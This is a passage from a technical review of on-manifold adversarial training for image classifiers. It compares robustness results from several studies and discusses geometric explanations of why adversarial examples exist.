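The classifiers were ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design, trained with five attack steps per image and a pixel limit ε of 4/255. The tests used 50 steps.

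| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50-step pixel PGD | Robust accuracy, 50-step latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Standard adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold adversarial | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both combined | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over normal training, while standard adversarial training lowered it by 1.4 points. With 7,200 test images, the standard error of each clean accuracy is about half a point, so the rise is unlikely to depend on which images happened to be in the test set. But Lin and colleagues give only one figure per method and don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

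The on-manifold classifier got only 0.25% of the 7,200 images right under the pixel attack. The classifier from standard adversarial training fell to 7.23% under the latent attack. Each method protected mainly against the attack used in its own training. Lin and colleagues point out that the latent search never produces an image off the generator's surface, so the on-manifold classifier is never trained to handle one.

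They also trained a classifier with a single latent step instead of five. It reached 80.77% clean accuracy, the highest of all, but only 20.19% robust accuracy under the latent attack. Using the illustrative compute figures from earlier, an update takes 5 units with one step and 21 with five. In this experiment, the shorter search was therefore the better choice for anyone who only wanted better clean accuracy.

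This result complicates the claim that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization. The one-step classifier was more accurate than the five-step classifier but less robust on the manifold. The classifier from standard adversarial training was slightly less accurate than the normal one but more robust on the manifold. Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images, whereas a latent attack searches near each image for the one the classifier handles worst. More training data seems to improve both accuracy and on-manifold robustness, but a change of training method can improve one while worsening the other.

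### Training against both attacks at once

Since each method covers what the other leaves open, Lin and colleagues combine them. Their dual manifold adversarial training solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n)+\delta;\, w),\, y_n\big) + \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big) \Big\}$$

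The first loss term perturbs the pixels of the decoded image, as in standard adversarial training. The second perturbs the latent code before decoding it. The classifier trains on one adversarial example of each kind for every image, and the two losses have equal weight.

The combined classifier kept nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy. It was 7 points less accurate than the on-manifold classifier under the latent attack, and 1 point less accurate than the standard adversarially trained classifier under the pixel attack. The 1-point difference could be chance, but two other comparisons show a larger loss of pixel robustness.

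The first of these uses TRADES, a variant of standard adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. Lin and colleagues added a matching penalty for latent perturbations. This raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17% and robust accuracy under the latent attack from 8.92% to 26.82%, but lowered robust accuracy under the pixel attack from 46.06% to 42.57%. The other comparison uses the original photographs instead of their reconstructions. The combined classifier had 34.63% robust accuracy under the pixel attack, compared with 37.32% for the classifier from standard adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues had already found, on simpler images, that adding on-manifold examples to standard adversarial training improved accuracy and reduced robustness.

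Under the same illustrative compute estimates, the combined method also uses 4.5 times as much compute per update as standard adversarial training, and it trains on twice as many adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues did not give standard adversarial training the same compute, for instance through a larger network, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

### Attacks that the training did not include

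A defence that works only against the attack it was trained on has limited use, because an attacker can choose another. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes unseen attacks as a major remaining challenge for traditional adversarial training. Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers against seven attacks that none had been trained on.

The fog and snow attacks overlay patterns that resemble weather, and the elastic attack warps the image. The Gabor attack adds a striped texture, and the JPEG attack changes the image in its compressed form. The attacker optimizes each of these five changes to mislead the classifier. The last two attacks can change any pixel but limit the L2 or L1 norm of the perturbation, whereas training limited the largest change to any single pixel value. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the seven attacks.

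| Unseen attack | Standard, reconstructions | On-manifold, reconstructions | Combined, reconstructions | Standard, original photographs | Combined, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% | 23.28% | 36.25% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% | 45.88% | 50.56% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% | 46.72% | 54.14% |
| Gabor | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% | 46.17% | 45.39% |
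| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% | 9.00% | 13.29% |
| L2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% | 39.72% | 48.42% |

For each of the four defended classifiers, Lin and colleagues report the same numbers under the L1 attack for the reconstructions as for the photographs. This is probably a copying error, so those numbers deserve little weight.

On-manifold training alone did about as well as standard adversarial training against fog and elastic warping, but very badly against the Gabor, JPEG and L2 attacks. Fog and warping change an image smoothly over large areas, much as weather or a new viewpoint might. The other three can add fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. So on-manifold training seems to help against unfamiliar attacks that resemble natural variation, although six attacks are too few to establish a rule.

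The combined classifier did better than standard adversarial training on all six attacks against the reconstructions. Part of this lead reflects its higher clean accuracy. We can adjust for this by dividing each classifier's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy. On this measure, the combined classifier keeps 41% of its correct answers under fog, and the standard one keeps 27%. Under the L2 attack, the shares are 66% and 57%. The lead is small for snow, at 66% against 63%, and reverses for Gabor, at 66% against 69%.

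The L2 result is surprising because on-manifold training alone gave hardly any protection against that attack. The latent examples apparently help only when the classifier also trains on pixel perturbations. Lin and colleagues suggest that training in latent space makes the classifier rely more on meaningful features and less on fragile pixel patterns, but they don't test this directly. The gain is less consistent when training uses TRADES. Adding the latent penalty raised robust accuracy from 46.36% to 55.09% under the L2 attack and from 18.14% to 30.64% under fog, but lowered it by about a percentage point under snow and Gabor.

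The test on original photographs matters most for practical use, and there the combined classifier kept its lead on five of the six attacks. Clean accuracy on the photographs was 67.21% after normal training, 71.08% after standard adversarial training, 73.88% after on-manifold training and 74.72% after combined training. The accuracy of the classifier from the one-step latent search was the highest, at 79.15%.

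These clean accuracies are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained normally on photographs. All the classifiers were trained on reconstructions, and the normally trained one lost 7.5 points when tested on photographs. A normal classifier trained on photographs, the obvious choice in practice, would probably score well above 67.21%, and Lin and colleagues don't report whether on-manifold training would still beat it. Their results do show that adversarially trained classifiers handle the change from reconstructions to photographs better.

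### Why did clean accuracy fall on CIFAR-10?

Xiao and colleagues ran similar experiments on ordinary images, without first projecting them onto a generator. Their label-conditioned VAE used latent codes of 10 numbers for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. They set η to 1 and ε to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for MNIST, and η to 0.1 and ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They reused the CIFAR-10 settings for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes.

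| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, pixel PGD | Robust accuracy, latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Standard adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | On-manifold adversarial | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both combined | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
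| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold adversarial | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both combined | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | On-manifold adversarial | 45.21% | 1.21% | 10.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both combined | 48.34% | 25.55% | 10.12% |

The two robustness columns support Lin and colleagues' findings. On all three datasets, on-manifold training left the classifier vulnerable to pixel attacks, and standard adversarial training left it vulnerable to latent attacks. Combined training again provided much of the protection of each. These experiments are new and use a different generative model, so they confirm the pattern independently.

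On-manifold training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%, which more than doubled the share of wrong answers. This drop was larger than the one from standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 22 points. On MNIST it fell by only 0.19 points, or 19 images in a test set of 10,000, which may be chance.

A weak generator is the most likely cause of the fall in clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues write that their VAE could not model CIFAR-10 well and that even a small change to the latent code blurred the image, so they chose the low budget of 0.1. They don't connect the blur with the fall in clean accuracy, but a classifier trained on blurred images may well do worse on sharp ones. They have the same reservation about the VAE on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell most. They also found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could rise when they searched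 only along directions estimated from the training images, without a VAE.

Lowering η doesn't solve this problem. Even at η = 0, the decoder returns a reconstruction instead of the original image, so any blur remains. Lin and colleagues avoided the mismatch because both their training images and their main test images were reconstructions. A simple control would be to train a classifier on reconstructions without any search. If its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images also fell to about 79%, the drop would come from the VAE rather than the adversarial examples.

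Decoded images that change class but keep their old label could contribute to the 13-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. But with the shared VAE-GAN of Stutz and colleagues, such images lowered accuracy only slightly below that of normal training. Mislabelled images would have to be much more common on CIFAR-10 to explain a drop that large.

The amount of data may explain why there was no gain, but not why the loss was so large. Stutz and colleagues found the clearest gains with few training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, more than their largest training set. They also filled half of every batch with ordinary images, which should limit the harm from bad decoded ones. Xiao and colleagues also add adversarial examples to the ordinary training data, but don't give the proportion.

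Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, in which clean accuracy rises from 74.72% to 78.10%. These are Lin and colleagues' figures for On-Manifold ImageNet, so they don't count as a replication. The only entry that differs is the robust accuracy of on-manifold training under pixel PGD, which is 0.25% in Lin and colleagues' paper and 0.03% in Xiao and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues report 0.03% for the one-step latent search.

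### Weaknesses in the tests

Latent attacks in these studies usually go through the same generator that produced the training examples. High robust accuracy then shows only that the classifier handles images from this generator, including its particular flaws, and not all the natural variation in the data. Stutz and colleagues went a little further by training classifiers with class-specific VAE-GANs and attacking them through a VAE-GAN shared by all classes. But both generators had the same design and training procedure, so they may have had similar flaws. A stronger test would attack through a different kind of generator, such as a diffusion model.

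The MNIST results of Xiao and colleagues show that accuracy under a latent attack can be misleading. Their on-manifold classifier was right on 99.66% of the images under a one-step latent attack, compared with 98.63% without an attack. The decoded images must have been easier to classify than the real ones, even after the attack. The VAE may have turned odd handwriting into more typical digits. It also receives the correct label, so its images may contain traces of the label that the classifier has learned to detect. Either way, the accuracy of 96.78% under the stronger latent attack probably overstates how well the classifier handles unusual handwriting.

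On CIFAR-10, the bias could run in the opposite direction. The accuracy of the normal classifier fell from 91.80% on real images to 3.41% under the latent attack, but some of those errors may come from blur alone. Xiao and colleagues don't report the accuracy on decoded images without an attack, which is needed to separate the two effects. This problem doesn't arise in the main tests on On-Manifold ImageNet, because the clean images there are already decoded.

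Measured robustness also depends on the choice of pixel attack. The on-manifold classifier of Lin and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 21.68% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, but only 0.25% against 50 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed that the classifier had almost no robustness to pixel attacks.

Even a test with 50 steps of PGD may overstate the combined method's robustness. Lin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum. This lowers the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by less than 0.1 points, from 38.88% to 38.80%, but that of combined training by 1.2 points, from 37.86% to 36.66%. A wider range of attacks might reveal more weaknesses. When Lin and colleagues tested attacks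 unseen in training, they left out the most extreme strengths used in the work that introduced those attacks. Stutz and colleagues used more varied pixel attacks, including a different optimization method and adversarial examples made for another network, and reached the same conclusions.

In their preprint, Lin and colleagues describe projecting the ImageNet photographs into StyleGAN's ordinary space of style codes, but in the conference version they describe using the extended space. The accuracies are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which space the latent budget η of 0.02 refers to, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

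The small scale of the experiments also limits the conclusions. The digits, letters and clothing are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, the CelebA faces are 56 × 48, and the CIFAR images are 32 × 32. On-Manifold ImageNet has more varied pictures but only ten broad classes, compared with 1,000 in the usual ImageNet task. A generator for 1,000 classes would have to model more kinds of image and keep more classes distinct.

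### Later results

The journal *Pattern Recognition* published the study by Xiao and colleagues in 2025, three years after it first appeared. More recently, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, use a pretrained autoencoder during standard adversarial training to pull each adversarial example back towards the normal images. This weakens the attack and makes the correct label easier to learn. They report better robustness than earlier adversarial training methods. Their method starts from pixel perturbations, whereas on-manifold training searches the latent code directly, so their results don't settle whether the latent search improves clean accuracy.

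On-manifold examples may also have uses beyond accuracy and robustness. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which such examples improved model compression and uncertainty calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

Other methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that made on-manifold training attractive. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training with a mixture of perturbation limits and extra weight on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 92.77% clean accuracy and 44.85% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a larger network reached 94.19% and 48.27%. Xiao and colleagues got 80.72% and 50.18% with standard adversarial training. The training and tests differ, so these figures allow only a rough comparison, but they suggest that a new experiment on CIFAR-10 should compare on-manifold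 training with newer methods as well as the standard adversarial training of 2017.

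## Why does robustness on the manifold not carry over to perturbations off it?

On-manifold training exposes a classifier only to changes in the directions in which real data vary. A pixel attack can also change the input in all the other directions, and the training doesn't control how the classifier responds to those changes. A two-input classifier is enough to show the effect.

### A two-dimensional example

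Suppose the data manifold is the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). A linear classifier computes the score x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts the first class when the score is positive. It classifies both points correctly. Its decision boundary is the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 0.

An attacker who stays on the manifold has to move (1, 0) all the way to the origin, a distance of 1. An attacker who can leave the manifold needs a much smaller step. The shortest distance from a point to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector:

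$$\frac{|1 + 4\cdot 0|}{\sqrt{1^2+4^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.24$$

The nearest point on the boundary is (0.94, −0.24), almost straight below (1, 0).

Training could fix this by shrinking the second weight. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, the score s and the label y, which is 1 or −1. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), the gradient for the second weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = -\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{ys}}$$

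Every on-manifold example has x₂ = 0, so this gradient is always zero. On-manifold adversarial training leaves w₂ at 4, however thorough its search.

Training can instead use perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The worst perturbation moves (1, 0) to (0.88, −0.49), where the score is −1.06 and the prediction is wrong. Because x₂ is no longer zero, the gradient step shrinks w₂. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights from (1, 4) to (1.65, 3.64), and the distance to the boundary grows from 0.24 to 0.41. An on-manifold step with the same limit trains on (0.5, 0) and changes the weights to (1.19, 4), so the distance grows only to 0.28.

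The on-manifold step helps a little because a larger w₁ also turns the boundary away from the manifold. With only one off-manifold direction, further training would soon bring the distance to 0.5, but images have thousands. If the classifier had 3,000 off-manifold inputs, each with a weight of 4, the distance would start at 0.005, and w₁ would have to exceed 126 to bring it to 0.5. Training would stall long before that because the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At w₁ = 20, the gradient from (1, 0) is about two billionths.

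### Do real attacks leave the manifold?

Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary adversarial examples are from the manifold. For each adversarial example x̃, they looked for the closest point on the manifold, its projection π(x̃), and computed the distance ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂. On FONTS, they could search the known manifold directly. On EMNIST, where the manifold is unknown, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of each example. They then approximated the manifold locally with the flat space spanned by the directions from the original image to these neighbours.

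On FONTS, projecting a perturbed image onto the manifold almost always gave the original image, so the perturbed image's distance from the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation. The results on EMNIST were similar. Ordinary attacks therefore leave the manifold almost at a right angle.

This finding shows that attacks make little use of directions along the manifold, but not that they favor perpendicular ones. Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. For example, a random direction in the 784-dimensional space of EMNIST images has on average only 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace.

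Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold at a right angle. If training has made the loss nearly constant on the manifold around an image, the gradient has almost no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient moves almost directly away from the manifold. In the two-dimensional example, the loss still changes a little along the manifold, so the attack moves one unit sideways for every four units down.

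Xiao and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier but confined the perturbation to 500 of the 3,072 possible directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when they chose the directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and to 22% when they chose those in which the images vary least. So high-variance directions can be more useful to an attacker than low-variance ones. This may not mean that perturbations on the manifold do more damage than those off it, because 500 is far more than the 13 to 34 dimensions that the neighbour-based methods estimate for CIFAR-10. The manifold is also probably curved, so a step within the 500 high-variance directions may still leave it.

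### Codimension and the tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, place each class on its own manifold. They call the number of off-manifold dimensions, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold, the codimension. To withstand every perturbation of size ε, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the data, a region they call a tube. The tube around a curve in three-dimensional space is like the insulation around a wire, and the training data all lie on the wire.

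The tube around the manifold has as many dimensions as the whole input space, even if the manifold has only a few. A classifier can therefore be right at every point on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube. The classifier x₁ + 4x₂ is an example.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that a robust boundary exists if the classes are far enough apart. They define the decision axis as the set of points equally close to two or more class manifolds, with no other manifold closer. If ε is smaller than the distance from the data to this axis, a classifier that uses the axis as its boundary labels every point in the tube correctly. In the two-dimensional example, the axis is the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is robust to any perturbation smaller than 1.

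The decision axis, which is the most robust boundary between the classes, depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes on concentric spheres. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary under the L2 norm lies halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from each. By the formula in their proof, the best boundary under the L∞ norm comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere, so no boundary can be the most robust under both norms. They expect the same for most real data but prove it only for simple shapes. If they are right, even robustness to off-manifold perturbations carries over only partly from one norm to another.

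High codimension gives an attacker more directions to try, but the learning method determines whether attacks in those directions succeed. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, would learn exactly x₁ = 0 as its decision boundary from the two points in the example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that such classifiers are robust when the training points cover the manifold densely enough.

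### Errors on the manifold itself

Codimension cannot explain every adversarial example. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also studied concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional manifold, so only one direction leads off it. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points. They attacked it with PGD, rescaling each perturbed point after every step to keep it on its original sphere and preserve its true class.

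The attack still found errors. From a point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that some of this is unavoidable. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, with p at least 0.5 but below 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

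$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. To double the distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to less than two in a million.

On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small set of errors lies close to most other points. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole, so most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a cap covering 1% of it begins only about 10% of the way from the centre to the pole.

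The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the result as holding "even for an optimal classifier", but Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples on them. The 2026 paper also describes a proof by Shafahi and colleagues that covers perfect classifiers but assumes that the probability density of each class stays below a fixed limit. Data on a low-dimensional manifold violate this assumption because all their probability lies in a region with no volume.

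The spheres may also exaggerate the problem for images. The effect weakens in lower dimensions, and when Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image data are well below 100. But image classifiers train on far fewer examples than the 50 million used for the spheres, so they have more ordinary errors for an on-manifold attack to find.

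### Which directions does each kind of training change?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how a decision boundary could end up so close to the data. In this model, the boundary first moves towards the image manifold until the two nearly coincide. Later in training, it develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary is then perpendicular to the manifold, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are tiny and look like noise. Shamir and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and natural data support this model.

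The model may also explain why on-manifold training doesn't help against pixel attacks. An on-manifold example can reveal a misplaced dimple, but a shallow dimple is enough to classify it correctly. Perturbations that leave the manifold force the dimples to become deeper.

The argument about the weight of 4 extends to networks with a hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and the gradient for its weights is a multiple of the input. If every input lies in a flat subspace, every gradient does too, so the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks of this kind.

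On-manifold adversarial examples lie in the same subspace, so they can't change the leftover weights either. Weight decay, which reduces all weights slightly at every step, would shrink the leftover weights without any adversarial search. The argument is less strict for real manifolds, which are probably curved. A direction perpendicular to the manifold at one image may run along it at another, so training does change some of these weights.

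Xiao and colleagues calculate what each kind of training does in a simple statistical model. The two classes are Gaussian, with opposite means and the same variances. The data vary in only q directions, so the manifold is a flat q-dimensional space. Training fits a mean and a variance for each direction, and the classifier gives less weight to directions with larger fitted variances.

In this model, standard adversarial training multiplies the variance λ of a direction by

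$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

Here L sets the penalty on large perturbations, so a smaller L means a stronger attack. The factor is larger for smaller variances. On-manifold training instead multiplies every on-manifold variance by the same factor, 1/2 + 1/L + √(1/4 + 1/L), and leaves the off-manifold variances at zero. The table illustrates this with L = 10 for both.

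| True variance of the direction | Fitted variance, standard adversarial training | Fitted variance, on-manifold training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| 0 (off the manifold) | 0.1 | 0 |

Standard adversarial training thus reduces the classifier's reliance on off-manifold directions, in which the data hardly vary. On-manifold training doesn't change that reliance, just as it never changed the weight of 4.

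The model also explains why standard adversarial training protects little against latent attacks. The model's loss contains the squared size of a perturbation in each direction divided by the variance along that direction, so a small step where there is almost no variance raises the loss greatly. A norm-bounded search therefore uses its perturbation budget in these low-variance directions and rarely produces on-manifold examples.

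These theorems rest on strong assumptions. Xiao and colleagues could not solve the original min-max problem, so they solved a version that limits the average size of the perturbations instead of the size of each one. Their model also fits a distribution to the data, whereas a neural network is trained to separate classes. The model also doesn't explain why on-manifold training improves on-manifold robustness. If all the on-manifold variances grow by the same factor, every score shrinks by that factor but keeps its sign, so the classifier makes the same decisions.

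Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked trained classifiers and measured how the resulting images varied. The attacked images varied more than the originals in the directions of highest variance after on-manifold training, and in the directions of lowest variance after standard adversarial training.

### Is on-manifold robustness only generalization?

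Stutz and colleagues' claim that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization" holds for a classifier that makes no errors anywhere on the manifold. Real classifiers make some errors, and their on-manifold robustness depends on where those errors are.

Suppose the manifold is a line of length 1, and a classifier is wrong on a total length of 0.0001. Its test error is 0.01%, however the errors are arranged. If they form a single block, an attack that can move an input by 0.005 succeeds from about 1% of the points on the line. If they form 100 evenly spaced segments, the same attack succeeds from every point.

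The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on 50 million points resembles the second case, since its errors were too rare to find by random testing but close to typical points. They also started a simpler network from weights that separated the spheres perfectly and continued ordinary training. The average loss on test data kept falling, yet after 1,000 steps their attack could find errors. So training can improve the average loss while making on-manifold robustness worse. Accuracy and on-manifold robustness diverged similarly in the one-step and five-step searches of Lin and colleagues.

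Stutz and colleagues mostly varied the number of training images, and more images reduce errors everywhere. Their claim holds for that comparison but not for every change of training method. Even in their experiments, accuracy and on-manifold robustness were less closely linked on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to generated examples that differed too much from the classifier's real errors.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

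Stutz and colleagues discuss a two-feature version of the dataset from which Tsipras and colleagues derived a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The first feature matches the label (1 or −1) in, say, 90% of cases. The second is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The second feature is far more informative, so an accurate classifier has to rely on it. But an attacker who can change that feature by 6 can make each class look like the other, and the classifier then fails.

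Suppose an input from the first class has the features −1 and 3. The attack changes them to −1 and −3, which are typical of the second class. Given only these two numbers, the odds are more than 100 million to one that the input belongs to the second class. Stutz and colleagues object on this basis that the attack changes the true label.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what determines the true label. A handwritten digit's label depends on what the image shows, so a 5 redrawn as a 6 is a 6. Whether a message is spam depends on who sent it and why, so an advertisement that a spammer rewrites to read like a letter from a colleague is still spam, and a filter that lets it through has made an error. The conflict is real for spam because the filter needs the informative features and the attacker can change them.

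Perturbations that leave the manifold don't by themselves force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Small pixel perturbations rarely change the label of a photograph. People still recognize the objects, so human vision is both accurate and robust to these perturbations. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's geometry, a classifier can also be both whenever the classes' tubes don't overlap. In the two-dimensional example, the boundary x₁ = 0 makes no errors on the data and withstands every perturbation smaller than 1.

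Perturbations off the manifold make learning harder. Stutz and colleagues point out that in standard adversarial training, a classifier has to learn to ignore noise patterns in addition to its actual task. With limited data, this can lower accuracy, although more data can make up for it. Su and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across 18 ImageNet classifiers, but those classifiers differed in design and training, so the comparison doesn't show that improving accuracy reduces robustness.

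The CIFAR-10 results showed that staying on the manifold doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The accuracy loss in current methods therefore seems to come from limited data and imperfect training rather than from a general law, except where an attacker can change the informative features without changing the label.

### Two newer explanations

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the shape of the data to the shape of the classifier's own categories. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cats, as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

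$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions.

For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The network therefore confidently labels a vast range of noise images as cats. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to every image, so a small perturbation is enough to move a dog picture into it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower ratio, but even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250.

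Part of this pattern may come from the way they sample. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a small change, the sample is still mostly noise and the ratio stays high. A high ratio and a short distance to the set may then both result from the same fragility, without one causing the other. The distances in their theoretical model are also much larger than those in real attacks. The model predicts that the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set fills the space, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.

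Salvatore and colleagues' results fit the account of off-manifold weakness well, although they say that the manifold hypothesis "can't be the full explanation" because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Learning only from real images doesn't train a network to reject noise, and on-manifold training adds no examples that would. If this account is right, a classifier should have nearly as high a participation ratio after on-manifold training as a normal one has. Measuring that ratio would test the account directly.

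Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store information. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's activation.

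In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet18, an image classifier, only indirect measures were available. The estimated number of active features in its last stage rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a PGD attack.

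Superposition could explain why models trained on the manifold remain vulnerable to perturbations off it. An input that activates hundreds of unrelated features at once is unlikely to resemble real data, and on-manifold training would not produce one. But Gorton and Lewis don't measure how far their adversarial examples are from a data manifold, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

The superposition results would undercut the manifold explanation if superposition caused vulnerability regardless of the data's shape. The experiments with small networks can't show whether it does, because making features rarer also changes the data. When each feature is active 10% of the time, a typical input has only about ten active features and can vary in about ten of the 100 directions. Codimension therefore rises along with superposition, and either could be making the networks more vulnerable.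 Varying only the width of the hidden layer while keeping the data fixed would help separate the two.

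## Do generative models help more as a source of extra training data?

On-manifold training searches a generator's latent space for hard examples. A simpler method is to draw many images from the same generator once, label them and add them to the training set for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy against pixel attacks from about 57% to nearly 74% between 2020 and 2024, whereas on-manifold training gave almost no protection against them.

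### How the method works

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, train the classifier on real and generated images together:

$$\min_{w}\ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat x+\delta;\,w),\,\hat y\big)\Big]$$

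The first term is standard adversarial training on the real images x. The second applies the same training to the generated images x̂ with their labels ŷ, and α sets the share of real images. The attack changes only pixels, so training doesn't require gradients through the generator or latent codes for the training images.

Generated images add points on or near the data manifold, and the pixel attack explores the surrounding tube, which on-manifold training never does.

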